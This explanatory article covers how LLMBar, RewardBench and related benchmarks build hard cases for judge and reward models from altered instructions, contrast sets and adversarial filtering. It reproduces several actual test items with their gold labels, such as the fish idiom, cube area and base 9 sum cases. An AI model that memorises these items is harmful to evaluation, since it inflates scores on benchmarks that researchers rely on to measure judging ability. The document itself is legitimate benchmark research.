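# Hard test cases for language models made by altering instructions and comparing the answers

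## What is a test case made from an altered instruction?

A test case made from an altered instruction helps developers check whether a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, does what its user asked. They take a request, change it slightly on purpose, and use the answers to the two versions as a test. The request, with any text or data that comes with it, is the *instruction*, and the changed version is the *altered instruction*. Researchers began using this method because models were scoring near the maximum on some ordinary tests, while other tests relied on labels that were partly a matter of taste.

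*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LLMBar, a test set of 419 answer pairs. In one case, the instruction is "What does the phrase 'smaller fish to fry' mean?" The first answer explains that the phrase refers to dealing with smaller or simpler tasks before larger ones, and adds a rather muddled sentence about a laissez-faire attitude. The second explains that "bigger fish to fry" is an idiom for having more important matters to attend to. The first answer is better because the second, though clear and correct, explains a different phrase.

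To produce the wrong answer, the researchers had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, write a new instruction similar to the original, and GPT-4 changed "smaller" to "bigger". ChatGPT answered the new instruction, and the researchers presented its answer as a response to the original. An answer reused this way is called a *mismatched answer*. A person skimming could easily mistake this one for a correct answer, because the familiar idiom mentions bigger fish.

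### Judges, labels and scores

The model under test in the fish case only has to choose between two answers, not explain any idioms itself. A *judge model* is a language model prompted or trained to say which of two answers is better, or to grade one answer. Developers use judge models because human judgments are slow and expensive to collect. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three setups: the judge compares two answers and may declare a tie, scores a single answer, or grades with a reference solution provided. LLMBar uses the first setup but does not allow ties.

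A *reward model* does a related job with a number. It takes an instruction $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $r(x, y)$, which developers mainly use to train other models towards high-scoring answers. As Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, explain, people first choose between pairs of answers, and training then fits the scores so that they predict those choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_1)}}{e^{r(x, y_1)} + e^{r(x, y_2)}}$$

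If a reward model gives two answers equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being preferred. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a probability of about 73%. To use a reward model as a judge, one scores both answers and picks the one with the higher score.

A *judge benchmark* is a test set of answers with verdicts that are treated as correct, called *gold labels*. Zeng and colleagues write each case as $(I, O_1, O_2, p)$: an instruction, two answers, and a gold label $p$ of 1 or 2. The main score is pairwise accuracy, the share of cases in which the judge's choice matches the gold label, so random guessing scores about 50%.

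Accuracy alone may not reveal that a judge is reacting to the order of the answers. *Positional agreement* is the share of cases in which a judge gives the same verdict after the two answers swap places. When Zheng and colleagues tested this on pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict 65% of the time and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, 24%. Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first in 75% of cases. LLMBar's accuracy figures average over both orders, so a judge that always picks the first answer scores 50%, with a positional agreement of zero. High agreement doesn't prove that a judge is good, because one that always picks the longer answer would have perfect positional agreement and could still be wrong every time. The measure is not useful for reward models, because they score each answer separately.

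### Two designs

The fish case belongs to the design in which a judge must reject a mismatched answer. It tests whether the judge's verdict depends on the instruction at all, or only on *surface quality*, meaning the length, polish, detail and formatting that make an answer look good whether or not it does what the user wanted. If the altered instruction were shown with the same two answers, the gold label would flip. A judge that ignores the instruction would give the same verdict both times and be wrong once. LLMBar keeps only one of the two versions, usually the one in which the wrong answer looks better, so a judge that relies on surface quality can score well below chance.

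In the other design, an *answering model* carries out both versions of the instruction rather than choosing between two answers, and the test is whether it meets the demands of each. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, start from a request for a blog post on sleeping well, of at least 400 words. They then reword the request, ask for around 450 words instead, or add a harmless demand about blank lines between paragraphs. They call such a group *cousin prompts*. A program can count the words, so marking this case doesn't require a judge model.

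In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) have the same model alter a question and then answer it. The model edits a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then tries to solve the edited version. Some models answer the original correctly, produce the edit, and then fail to choose "none of the above". The score needs no outside gold label because it compares the model's answer with its own edit. It therefore measures the model's consistency, which is a weaker standard than correctness.

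Judging and answering are separate skills, and being good at one does not make a model good at the other. Zheng and colleagues report an elementary maths problem that GPT-4 could solve when they posed it alone, but when they asked it to judge two candidate answers, it followed the wrong ones and misjudged them.

### Edits that keep the answer and edits that change it

Small edits to an instruction come in two kinds, and what counts as a good result depends on which kind it is.

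- An edit that keeps the correct answer: "at least 400 words" becomes "the post should be at least 400 words long".
- An edit that changes it: "smaller fish to fry" becomes "bigger fish to fry".

After a mere rewording, a good model should give the same answer as before. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) uses a measure built on that expectation. For a question $i$ with $N_i$ differently worded versions, let $n_i(y)$ be the number of versions that drew the answer $y$. Then

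$$C_i = \frac{\max_y n_i(y)}{N_i}$$

If eight of ten versions get the same answer, the score is 0.8. The score doesn't depend on whether that answer is correct, so a model that gives the same wrong answer all ten times gets a perfect 1. If someone applied the formula to edits that change the correct answer, it would reward a model for giving the same answer anyway.

The two kinds are harder to tell apart when instructions are open-ended. A fish idiom has one meaning, but a request for a blog post has many acceptable answers, and some will satisfy both versions of the instruction. For example, a 450-word post satisfies both "at least 400 words" and "around 450 words", while a 1,000-word post satisfies only the first. An answer written for the altered instruction may therefore still be acceptable under the original, so someone has to check that it violates the original before counting it as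 wrong.

In machine learning, an "adversarial example" usually means an input changed so that the model's output changes although the correct answer does not. LLMBar also labels its hard cases "adversarial", but in those built from altered instructions, the correct answer changes and the judge may fail to change its verdict.

### Contrast sets

Test cases made from altered instructions use an idea that is older than chatbots. Linguists call two words that differ in one sound and in meaning, such as "bat" and "pat", a minimal pair. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a procedure for testing language software.

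A model can do well on an ordinary test set by learning shortcuts. In one widely used dataset, the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, and the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in the cases where it does. A model that answers "no" whenever one of these words appears will usually be right. The test set can't reveal this shortcut because it has the same pattern as the training data.

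To remedy this, an expert takes one test example, the *pivot*, and writes a few close neighbours, most of them with a different correct answer. One pivot is a true sentence about a pair of photographs, describing two dogs of similar colour standing face to face. Changing "dogs" to "cats", or "two" to "three", makes the sentence false. The pivot's neighbours form a *contrast set*. A model achieves *contrast consistency* only if it answers every member of the set correctly.

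In symbols, let $x$ be the pivot with correct label $y$, let $d$ be a measure of distance between inputs, and let $\varepsilon$ be a small threshold. The "local decision boundary" around $x$ is the collection of all nearby inputs with their correct labels:

$$\{(x', y') \mid d(x, x') < \varepsilon\}$$

A contrast set $C(x)$ is any sample from that collection, typically with $y' \neq y$. If $\hat{y}(x')$ is the model's answer to $x'$, the model is consistent on the set when

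$$\hat{y}(x') = y' \quad \text{for every } (x', y') \in C(x)$$

The reported score is the share of sets that pass, and Gardner and colleagues count the pivot as a member of its set. In practice, experts measured the distance $d$ by judging whether two inputs were similar but meaningfully different, without a formula. They worked without a model in the loop to avoid tailoring the examples to one model's weaknesses, whereas LLMBar's makers did use one.

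On the photograph task, a leading model of the time got 76.4% of the original examples right and 61.1% of the altered ones, but was consistent on only 30.1% of the sets. Each set contains the pivot and about two altered examples, and a model with those accuracies whose errors fell at random would get all three right about 29% of the time. Most of the fall from 61% to 30% therefore comes from requiring every answer in a set to be right. Because of this rule, consistency scores from sets of different sizes are not comparable, and neither are reliable@k scores for different values of $k$, since reliable@k applies the same rule to groups of $k$ cousin prompts.

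A change of counting rule doesn't explain the drop from 76.4% to 61.1%. The altered examples also don't seem to be simply harder or badly labelled. On four other datasets, the researchers tested themselves and did nearly as well on the altered examples as on the originals. For film reviews they scored 93.9% on the altered examples and 94.3% on the originals, and their largest fall on any of the four datasets was 6.8 points.

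Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, carried the idea over to reward models and credit Gardner's work for it. Each of their cases has two similar instructions and the right answer to each. One instruction is about the three primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow), the other about those in additive models (red, green and blue). Call the instructions $I^A$ and $I^B$ and their answers $r^A$ and $r^B$. The reward model $R$ faces two tests:

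$$R(I^A, r^A) > R(I^A, r^B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R(I^A, r^A) > R(I^B, r^A)$$

One test keeps the instruction fixed and swaps the answer, as LLMBar does. The other keeps the answer fixed and swaps the instruction. Reward models that the researchers trained from LLaMA-7B, a small open model, passed the first test 53.6% of the time and the second 49.4%, which is close to guessing. People scored about 82% on both.

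### Why judge benchmarks needed objective labels

A contrast set only works if there is a correct answer. For chatbot answers that is often doubtful, so the early judge benchmarks asked people which answer they preferred. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the instruction was to formulate a question that requires a yes or no answer. The two answers were "Did you have lunch today?" and "Did you attend the meeting?", and the dataset recorded the lunch question as better. A judge model that picks the meeting question is marked wrong, even though both questions follow the instruction.

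The example comes from AlpacaFarm, which Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built with crowdworkers. Of 34 candidates, they kept 16, each of whom had agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time. Even so, a single annotator matched the majority vote of three others in only 66% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Their pool of prompted language models matched the majority in 65%. That could mean that the models judge as well as people do, or that in many of these pairs neither answer was better. The labels are not enough to tell which.

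Alongside this figure, Zeng and colleagues cite the 63% agreement between people on MT-Bench, and they compare both with a chance level of 50%. That comparison is unfair to MT-Bench because voters there could also declare a tie, so random voting would produce agreement 33% of the time, as Zheng and colleagues report. Without the ties, people agreed in 81% of cases. Leaving out ties inflates this figure, since it removes about a third of the comparisons, presumably the closest ones. Still, people's preferences on MT-Bench were much less arbitrary than 63% against 50% suggests, so AlpacaFarm is the safer evidence for the argument for objective labels. Lambert and colleagues provide further support, noting that disagreement between annotators caps accuracy on several older preference sets at 60 to 70%.

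An altered instruction builds the reason for the gold label into the test case, so the answer about bigger fish is wrong whatever a reader thinks of its style. Pairs of LLMBar's researchers who had not prepared the cases judged a sample of 80 and agreed on 94% of them.

Lambert and colleagues included all 419 LLMBar pairs in RewardBench, where they make up most of a 456-case section called Chat Hard. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses newly collected human prompts, and models score about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on RewardBench.

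Objective labels can also be made without altering instructions. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) split each instruction into its demands and check every answer against every demand, using a program where possible and human annotators otherwise. One answer counts as better than another only if it meets every demand that the other meets and at least one more. The competing answers all come from one model responding to the same instruction, which keeps differences in style small. The judge ranks several of these answers, and its score is the correlation between its ranking and the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge they tried, scored 0.609, while people scored 0.755.

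## How is a convincing wrong answer produced from an altered instruction?

In the sample case that Zeng and colleagues publish with the LLMBar data, the instruction asks for the implied meaning of "She is not what she used to be." One answer, "She is not as she once was", only rewords the sentence. The gold label marks the other answer, "She has changed substantially over time", as better.

Instructions and good answers are easy to find, but a convincing wrong answer is harder to produce because it has to look at least as good as the right one and still be wrong for a reason that a careful reader would accept. Zeng and colleagues produced their wrong answers in five ways.

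| Part of LLMBar | Cases | Where the wrong answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100 | Older collections of answer pairs, with corrections by hand |
| Neighbor | 134 | The stored answer to a similar instruction in the same dataset |
| GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT's answer to a new instruction that GPT-4 wrote |
| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4, on a request for an answer that only looks helpful |
| Manual | 46 | The researchers themselves |

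In LLMBar, only the Neighbor and GPTInst subsets use altered instructions. Together they supply 226 cases, which is 54% of LLMBar and 71% of the 319 "adversarial" cases outside the Natural set. To select the adversarial cases, the researchers dropped any candidate that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right, then checked the rest by hand.

### The Natural set

For the Natural set, the researchers sampled answer pairs from AlpacaFarm and from LLMEval², which pools 15 older preference datasets. In many of these pairs, neither answer was better. For example, the researchers removed a pair in which a user asks the model to hack into Tina's Facebook and both answers refuse in almost the same words, even though the dataset records one of them as better.

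The researchers repaired other pairs. One instruction from AlpacaFarm asked the model to invert the sentence "The trees were covered with snow." The first answer negated it ("The trees were not covered with snow") and the second swapped the nouns ("The snow was covered with trees"). AlpacaFarm's label favoured the second. Since "invert" could mean several things, the researchers changed the instruction to ask for a syntactic inversion, which changes the word order but keeps the sense. This made both answers wrong, so they replaced the second with "Covered with snow were the trees" and marked that as correct.

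So even a "natural" case can have a rewritten instruction and a rewritten answer. When Lambert and colleagues listed which model or person wrote each answer in RewardBench, they had to list the answers from LLMBar as "unknown", because editing had left the cases neither fully human-written nor fully model-written.

Some Natural cases contain the kind of trap deliberately built into the other subsets. For example, a user asks for an imaginative prediction of what happens when a chicken walks into a library. In one answer, the chicken explores the shelves for new books to read. In the other, people find the chicken disruptive and may ask it to leave. The second answer is more sensible but wrong, because the user asked for imagination.

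### Finding a similar instruction

For the Neighbor subset, the researchers created such traps deliberately, starting from three datasets of instructions with ready-made answers: Alpaca, whose answers come from an OpenAI model called text-davinci-003; OpenAssistant, whose answers come from people; and ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Given an instruction $I$ from one dataset $\mathcal{D}$, they searched the same dataset for an altered instruction $I'$ that was close to $I$ but not too close. "Altered" is used loosely here, since $I'$ is an existing instruction that could pass for an edited version of $I$.

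To measure closeness, they used INSTRUCTOR, a model that turns a text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. If $u$ and $v$ are the vectors for two instructions, their cosine similarity is

$$\text{sim}(I, I'') = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

This equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The altered instruction is then

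$$I' = \underset{I'' \in \mathcal{D},\ \text{sim}(I, I'') < \epsilon}{\arg\max}\ \text{sim}(I, I'')$$

In words: discard every instruction whose similarity to $I$ is at or above a threshold $\epsilon$, and take the most similar one that remains.

The choice of threshold matters a lot. Suppose the original asks for the surface area of a cube with side length 4, and the dataset contains these three instructions, with similarity scores invented for the illustration:

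- "Find the surface area of a cube whose sides are 4 long": 0.97
- "How do you calculate the surface area of a cube?": 0.88
- "Write a short poem about geometry": 0.45

With a threshold of 0.9, the search picks the question about the general method. This gives a usable case because an explanation of the method is on topic but doesn't supply the number. With a threshold of 0.99, the search picks the reworded version of the original, and its answer is correct. With a threshold of 0.5, it picks the poem, which a judge is unlikely to accept as an answer to a question about surface area.

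A threshold that is too low wastes effort, since the filter will discard the easy candidates, but one that is too high is more dangerous because it can put a false label into the test set. The researchers checked the cases manually to remove false labels, but missed at least one. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) describes a Neighbor case in which a user asks why 3D prints come loose from the printing surface and how to prevent it. The answer with the gold label suggests only that the surface may not be smooth enough, and advises using a smooth one. The supposedly wrong answer recommends glue stick or hairspray on the print bed, a higher bed temperature, a wider base under the object, and levelling the bed. It was probably written for a question about prints warping, but warping and detachment have many of the same causes and remedies, so it answers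 the user's question much better than the gold answer does.

A stricter threshold might have excluded this case, but no threshold can exclude every case like it, because the formula compares instructions and the label depends on answers. Two questions can have the same answer despite quite different wording, like the ones about detaching and warping, or different answers despite almost identical wording, like "smaller fish to fry" and "bigger fish to fry". Lowering the threshold removes some bad cases like the first pair, but it also removes good ones like the second.

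### Pairing a weak model with a stronger source

The wrong answer needs more than a similar instruction to be attractive. If the same model answered both versions of the instruction, the two answers would look about equally good, so a judge that ignored the instruction would score around 50%, about what guessing would give.

Zeng and colleagues took the wrong answer from a stronger source than the correct one. A version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, which was weak even by 2023 standards, answered the original instruction. For the altered instruction, they used the answer already in the dataset, which came from text-davinci-003, a person, or ChatGPT, depending on the dataset. The stronger source tends to write a fuller and better-formatted answer, but that answer responds to the altered instruction instead of the original. A judge that relies on surface quality should therefore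 score below 50%.

This has two drawbacks. The weak model may get the original wrong, which leaves a case with no right answer until someone repairs it. Mistakes in retrieval also do more harm. If the two instructions turn out to share an answer, the stronger source has probably answered the original better than the weak model did, so the gold label is backwards rather than just arbitrary. This happened with the 3D prints.

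The method also creates a pattern that a judge could exploit. If the plainer answer is nearly always right, a judge that always picks it will do well without reading the instructions. Wen and colleagues avoid this in IF-RewardBench by taking all competing answers from one model, but this also removes the deliberate conflict between appearance and correctness. The Natural set gives some protection because its pairs don't follow the weak-against-strong method.

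### The cube case from start to finish

The cube in the threshold illustration comes from a real Neighbor case, which Zeng and colleagues built as follows.

1. They took an Alpaca instruction that gave a side length of 4 and asked for the cube's surface area.
2. The search returned another Alpaca instruction: "How do you calculate the surface area of a cube?"
3. LLaMA-7B answered the original with a bare number, 144.
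4. Alpaca's stored answer to the general question became the mismatched answer. It explains the method in a couple of sentences and ends with the formula $6s^2$, where $s$ is the length of a side.
5. The candidate got through the filter, which means that the ChatGPT-based judges had not mostly preferred 144.
6. A researcher checked the arithmetic. A cube has six square faces, so the surface area is $6 \times 4^2 = 96$. The researcher replaced 144 with 96.

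The finished case, in the notation $(I, O_1, O_2, p)$, is:

- $I$: the request to calculate the surface area for side length 4
- $O_1$: 96
- $O_2$: the explanation of the general formula
- $p$, the gold label: 1

The label is correct because the user gave a length and asked for a calculation, and only one answer contains the result. A judge could even check that result by putting 4 into the formula from the mismatched answer, $6s^2$.

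The mismatched answer is flawed even as an answer to the question it was written for. Its explanation says to multiply the side length by itself twice, which leaves out the factor of six and could be read as instructions for finding the volume. Only the formula at the end is right. But the answer looks like a patient explanation, and "96" looks low-effort next to it.

The order of the steps also matters, because the judges in the filter saw the answer 144 before it was changed to 96. The mismatched answer contained a correct formula and 144 was wrong, so a judge had good reason to choose the mismatched answer. A judge that rejected 144 might have accepted 96, so the filter's verdicts don't show that the finished case is hard.

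### Asking GPT-4 for a new instruction

A search can only return instructions that somebody has already written. For the GPTInst subset, which includes the fish case, GPT-4 wrote the altered instruction instead. The researchers' prompt set three conditions:

1. The new instruction must be highly relevant to the original, but different from it.
2. A correct answer to the new instruction must look as much as possible like a correct answer to the original.
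3. A correct answer to the new instruction must nevertheless be a wrong answer to the original.

The relevance condition serves roughly the same purpose as the similarity search. The other two conditions have no counterpart in the retrieval formula because they concern the answers. They require a mismatched answer to resemble the right answer but still be wrong. In principle, this allows one-word edits such as "smaller" to "bigger", which a similarity threshold may well exclude.

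Meeting all three conditions was hard for the models of 2023. The researchers also tried ChatGPT as the writer, and it failed in almost all cases. GPT-4 managed it, but with little variety. Its usual method was to keep the sentence and swap a phrase or two for something related:

- starting an interesting conversation with a stranger became politely ending one
- "what can you do for me?" became "what can't you do for me?"
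- a sentence to improve about access to healthcare became one about access to education
- remorse over immoral actions became guilt over unethical behaviour

The swap from healthcare to education works well because an improved sentence about schools can't be an improved sentence about hospitals. The swap from remorse to guilt is much weaker. "Why do we feel remorse when we perceive our actions as being immoral?" means almost the same as its altered version, so a good answer to either would probably satisfy someone who had asked the other. GPT-4 wrote this near-paraphrase even though its prompt included the third condition.

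A swap can also produce nonsense. In one original instruction, the user was twice as old as their sister when the user was 14, and the sister is now 14. She was 7 then, so the user is now 21. GPT-4 changed this so that the user, at 14, was *half* as old as a brother who is now 14. The brother would have been 28 then, which is impossible if he is 14 now, and the arithmetic makes the user zero years old. An answer to this version would probably be wrong for the original, as intended, but it might also be too obviously confused to be convincing.

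Requests for creative writing pose a further problem because so many answers satisfy them. Land and Bikel discuss a GPTInst case that asks for a creative slogan for a typical environmental NGO. The gold answer is "Saving Our Planet, One Step at a Time", and the mismatched answer is "Preserving Nature's Symphony: Harmonizing for Wildlife Conservation". Judging by the second slogan's wording, GPT-4 had probably narrowed the request to a wildlife charity, which is still an environmental NGO. Land and Bikel call the choice between the slogans a matter of taste, and that seems right.

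Such cases appear to be a small minority. Land and Bikel collected verdicts from 114 models and looked for cases where the models that disagreed with the label were the stronger ones. At the cutoff they used for manual review, they flagged between 4.0% and 6.7% of the cases in each LLMBar subset. The same section of RewardBench also includes a group of MT-Bench pairs labeled using GPT-4's scores, and they flagged 17.8% of those pairs. Altering an instruction doesn't guarantee a correct label, but it seems to produce correct labels more often than relying on a model's ratings.

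GPTInst also contrasts plain answers with polished ones, but less strongly. The answer to the original instruction could come from LLaMA-7B or from the dataset, and for instructions from ShareGPT the dataset's answer is ChatGPT's own. In the slogan case ChatGPT wrote both answers, so neither had a stronger author and the case has to rely on the resemblance between them.

### Wrong answers without an altered instruction

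A more obvious way to get a convincing wrong answer is to ask for one. For GPTOut, Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-4 the original instruction and told it to act as an assistant that seems to respond correctly but is not really helpful. They asked for an answer that resembled a correct one as closely as possible, so that a person would not easily notice the problem.

GPT-4 usually failed to write a convincing wrong answer. Sometimes its answer was correct, and at other times the fault was obvious. For example, when it had to explain why 4/16 equals 1/4, it wrote that the number 4 was playing hide and seek in the fraction. The researchers discarded that answer.

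Altering the instruction is useful partly because models have difficulty writing subtly bad answers on purpose. To write one, a model has to work out what a good answer would be and then depart from it by the right amount. A model given an altered instruction just needs to answer that instruction competently. The answer becomes wrong only when someone pairs it with the original instruction.

The GPTOut cases that survived have less clear-cut labels, because the reader has to agree with the researchers about what counts as helpful, whereas with a mismatched answer one can point to the question it really answers. In one case, the instruction is "Make up a nickname for me." GPT-4's bad answer is "Sure, your new nickname is 'Nickname'." The answer marked as better doesn't offer a nickname, but asks the user for an interesting fact to base one on. The researchers reasonably argue that nobody would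 accept "Nickname" as a real nickname, but a strict reader could reply that the bad answer at least attempts the task. In another case, the instruction lists the numbers from 1 to 8 and asks for a sentence that reflects their order. The answer marked as better names the numbers and says that someone counted them in ascending order. The one marked as worse says that they run from the smallest to the largest, which also correctly describes their order.

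GPT-4 is also one of the judges that LLMBar tests, and Zeng and colleagues warn that it may have an unfair advantage on wrong answers it wrote itself. But they also list a preference for answers from similar models among the known biases of judge models, and in GPTOut that bias could instead pull GPT-4 towards the wrong answer.

For the Manual subset, the researchers wrote cases themselves, borrowing ideas from the other three subsets. One instruction asks what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The right answer, given in a single sentence, is that there was an independence referendum. The wrong answer is a paragraph about Catalonia's location, language, economy and independence movement, but it never mentions the referendum. It reads like a response to a different instruction, one asking for background on Catalonia in 2017.

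In a different kind of Manual case, a student wants a detailed plan for a national science competition. One answer is a plan for an eco-friendly alternative to plastic water bottles. The other has better formatting and a more polished tone, but it is a plan for a home-made time machine. It is on topic, and its only fault is that the project is impossible. To reject it, a judge needs to know some physics, or at least consider whether the plan could work.

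### Writing the answers first and changing the instruction afterwards

In Neighbor and GPTInst, the altered instruction comes first and the wrong answer is written in response to it. Zeng and colleagues also built smaller test sets, outside the 419 cases, in which they started from two fixed answers and changed the instruction to suit them.

To build a set called Constraint, researchers took a weak answer from LLaMA-7B and a stronger one from the dataset, both written for the same instruction. A program then searched for a rule about wording that the weak answer happened to satisfy and the stronger one broke, such as using exactly 23 words or never using the letter "f". The researchers added this rule to the instruction and stated that it took priority over the quality of the response, which made the weak answer the correct one. The labels of the 89 resulting cases are highly objective, because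 anyone can check them by counting words or looking for a letter.

The Negation set uses unhelpful answers of the GPTOut kind. The researchers put a request for an *unhelpful* response before the original instruction, which made the bad answer the right one. A companion set, Normal, has the same pairs with the original instruction. A judge that overlooks the added request would do well on Normal and badly on Negation.

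They did the same with sums. One instruction is to add 75 and 48 in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and each place is worth nine times the one to its right. In the units column, 5 + 8 makes thirteen, which is one nine and four ones, so the digit is 4 and 1 carries over. In the next column, 7 + 4 + 1 makes twelve, which is written 13 in base 9, so the correct answer is 134. The wrong answer is presented as a base 9 sum but is worked out in base 10, which gives 123. In the companion set, the instruction is to add 75 and 48 in base 10. The same two answers are used, and 123 is the correct one.

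These paired sets keep both versions of the instruction, unlike the fish and cube cases. They are what Gardner and colleagues call contrast sets, so a judge that always prefers the more helpful answer, or always prefers the ordinary sum, can't do well on both halves.

### Three wrong answers instead of one

RewardBench 2 includes a larger set built with a method like LLMBar's. For its Focus subset of 495 prompts, Malik and colleagues had a language model slightly rewrite users' prompts, then collected answers that missed the original request. Each case has one good answer and three of these off-topic ones, which lowers the score for random guessing from 50% to 25%.

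One prompt asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The three wrong answers discuss the bombings' influence on post-war international relations, their long-term environmental effects, and changes in American public opinion. These answers change the subject more than replacing "smaller" with "bigger" does, and each names its own topic in its opening sentence. A judge can therefore identify the right answer from the question and the first line of each answer. The answers also come from a pool of eight fairly capable models, whereas LLMBar deliberately pairs a weak model with a stronger source, so there is less reason to expect the wrong answers to look better than the right one.

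Malik and colleagues checked the method by hand, but not every case. Two instructions that share an answer could therefore go unnoticed more easily than in LLMBar, where researchers looked at every case. As a rough comparison, Land and Bikel's audit, at its looser cutoff, flagged about 10% of both the Focus cases and RewardBench's Chat Hard section, which is mostly LLMBar. Chat Hard also includes the less reliable MT-Bench pairs, so LLMBar's own rate is probably somewhat lower.

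## How are the hard cases selected, and how are their labels checked?

A mismatched answer can be too easy to reject, or it can be a correct answer that is labeled as wrong. Zeng and colleagues used a model to remove the easy candidates, then dealt with the false labels by hand.

The first step is *adversarial filtering*, which means keeping only the candidates that a chosen model gets wrong. The researchers used four judges from AlpacaFarm, all running on ChatGPT. Each judge compared the two answers twice, once in each order, which gave eight verdicts per candidate. The researchers dropped a candidate if five or more verdicts matched the intended label, so candidates with a four-four split stayed in.

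The researchers then read the remaining cases and discarded the faulty ones or repaired them, as with the cube's surface area. The Natural set went through this manual step but not the filter.

### How much eight votes remove

Suppose that each verdict is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. A candidate stays in if at most four of the eight verdicts are right, which happens with probability

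$$s(p) = \sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{8}{k} p^k (1-p)^{8-k}$$

For a judge that flips a coin, $p = 0.5$ and $s = 163/256$, so about 64% of candidates stay. More than half stay because candidates are also kept after a four-four split, which happens 27% of the time. About 6% stay if the judge is right 80% of the time, and about 0.5% if it is right 90% of the time.

Under these assumptions, the filter wouldn't make the test harder, even though it removes 94% of the candidates. If the judge has the same 80% chance of being right on every candidate, the 6% that remain are the ones where it did badly by chance, and it would get 80% of them right on a new attempt.

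Filtering lowers later scores only if the errors repeat. Let $p_i$ be the judge's chance of being right on candidate $i$. Its expected accuracy on the surviving cases, with fresh votes, is

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i \, s(p_i)}{\sum_i s(p_i)}$$

When all the $p_i$ are equal, this is $p$. Another judge might also be right 80% of the time, but always right on the same 80% of candidates and always wrong on the rest. Its eight votes on any candidate are identical, so the filter keeps 20% of the candidates instead of 6%, and the judge scores zero on them.

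ChatGPT was probably somewhere between these two judges. All eight vercits came from one model reading the same two answers, so it was likely to prefer the same answer under different prompts. The order of the answers can also make the verdicts depend on each other. A judge that always picks the first answer produces a four-four split every time, so every candidate stays in. ChatGPT had some of this bias. With a plain prompt, it gave the same verdict in both orders on only 54% of the finished adversarial cases. Some cases may therefore have stayed in because of this bias, even though their wrong answers weren't very convincing.

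Errors made under one prompt also may not reappear under another. The Negation set, where the user asks for an unhelpful response, went through a ChatGPT filter too. With a prompt that lists rules for judging, the March 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 84.7% on this set and the June version scored 20.3%. When the March version had to explain its reasoning before choosing, its score fell to 29.7%.

### Why ChatGPT scored below chance

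On the adversarial cases, with the plain prompt, ChatGPT scored 32.0%, Google's PaLM 2 scored 60.7% and GPT-4 scored 73.1%. Guessing would give 50%. ChatGPT scored low partly because Zeng and colleagues had thrown out the candidates it mostly got right. They warn that this filter makes the set harder for ChatGPT-based judges. The 32% therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT would do worse than chance on mismatched answers in general.

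Still, selection against ChatGPT's own quirks can't fully explain its low score on the adversarial cases. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, an open model from Meta, wasn't used in the filter and scored 32.6% on them. The two models were also close on the unfiltered Natural set, where ChatGPT scored 79.0% and LLaMA-2 77.0%, so LLaMA-2 should have done clearly better on the adversarial cases if the filter had mostly collected errors peculiar to ChatGPT. More likely, both models tend to prefer the same wrong answers. Falcon-180B-Chat, another open model, scored 47.6%, but this doesn't show much skill, because it picked the same answer after the two were swapped only 40% of the time, and verdicts that depend on the order of the answers pull a score towards 50%.

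*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) calculates how much a model's score falls when the model votes in the panel that filters a benchmark. A model's vote matters only when the other votes leave a case on the borderline. The filter then keeps the case if the model fails it and removes the case if the model passes. A model's own vote can therefore never raise its score on the remaining cases, as long as the same outputs are used for voting and scoring.

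The size of the loss depends on the panel. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, a member of a random eight-model panel lost 4.07 points by voting, while a member of a 96-model panel lost 0.39. About a third of the loss remained when Li scored the panel members on their answers to another prompt format that was not used in the vote. LLMBar's eight votes all came from ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's loss could well exceed four points. One could measure it by filtering the same candidates with a different model and comparing ChatGPT's scores on the two resulting sets.

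### The debate of 2020 and 2021

Researchers were already arguing about adversarial filtering before chatbots became judges. The case for it starts from shortcuts, like the telltale words that let a model guess whether one sentence follows from another. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, studied an algorithm called AFLite that removes such examples without anyone having to identify the shortcut:

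1. A language model converts every example into a list of numbers.
2. Many simple classifiers train on random portions of the data and predict the labels of the rest.
3. The algorithm removes the examples whose labels the classifiers predict most reliably.
4. It repeats the process on what remains, until few examples are that predictable or the set reaches a minimum size.

After AFLite filtered SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs with three possible labels, the accuracy of RoBERTa, a strong model of the time, fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. The accuracy of a version of RoBERTa that saw only one sentence of each pair fell from 72.0% to 48.5%. This second drop is good evidence that AFLite removed real shortcuts, because the task is to judge how two sentences relate, and one sentence shouldn't be enough for that.

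But people's accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, and Le Bras and colleagues accept that the algorithm may also have removed genuinely easy examples. The filter used numbers computed by RoBERTa, but this does not seem to be the main reason for RoBERTa's 30-point drop. When the filter used an older and weaker model instead, RoBERTa still fell to 78.9%, below the human score of 82.3% on that version.

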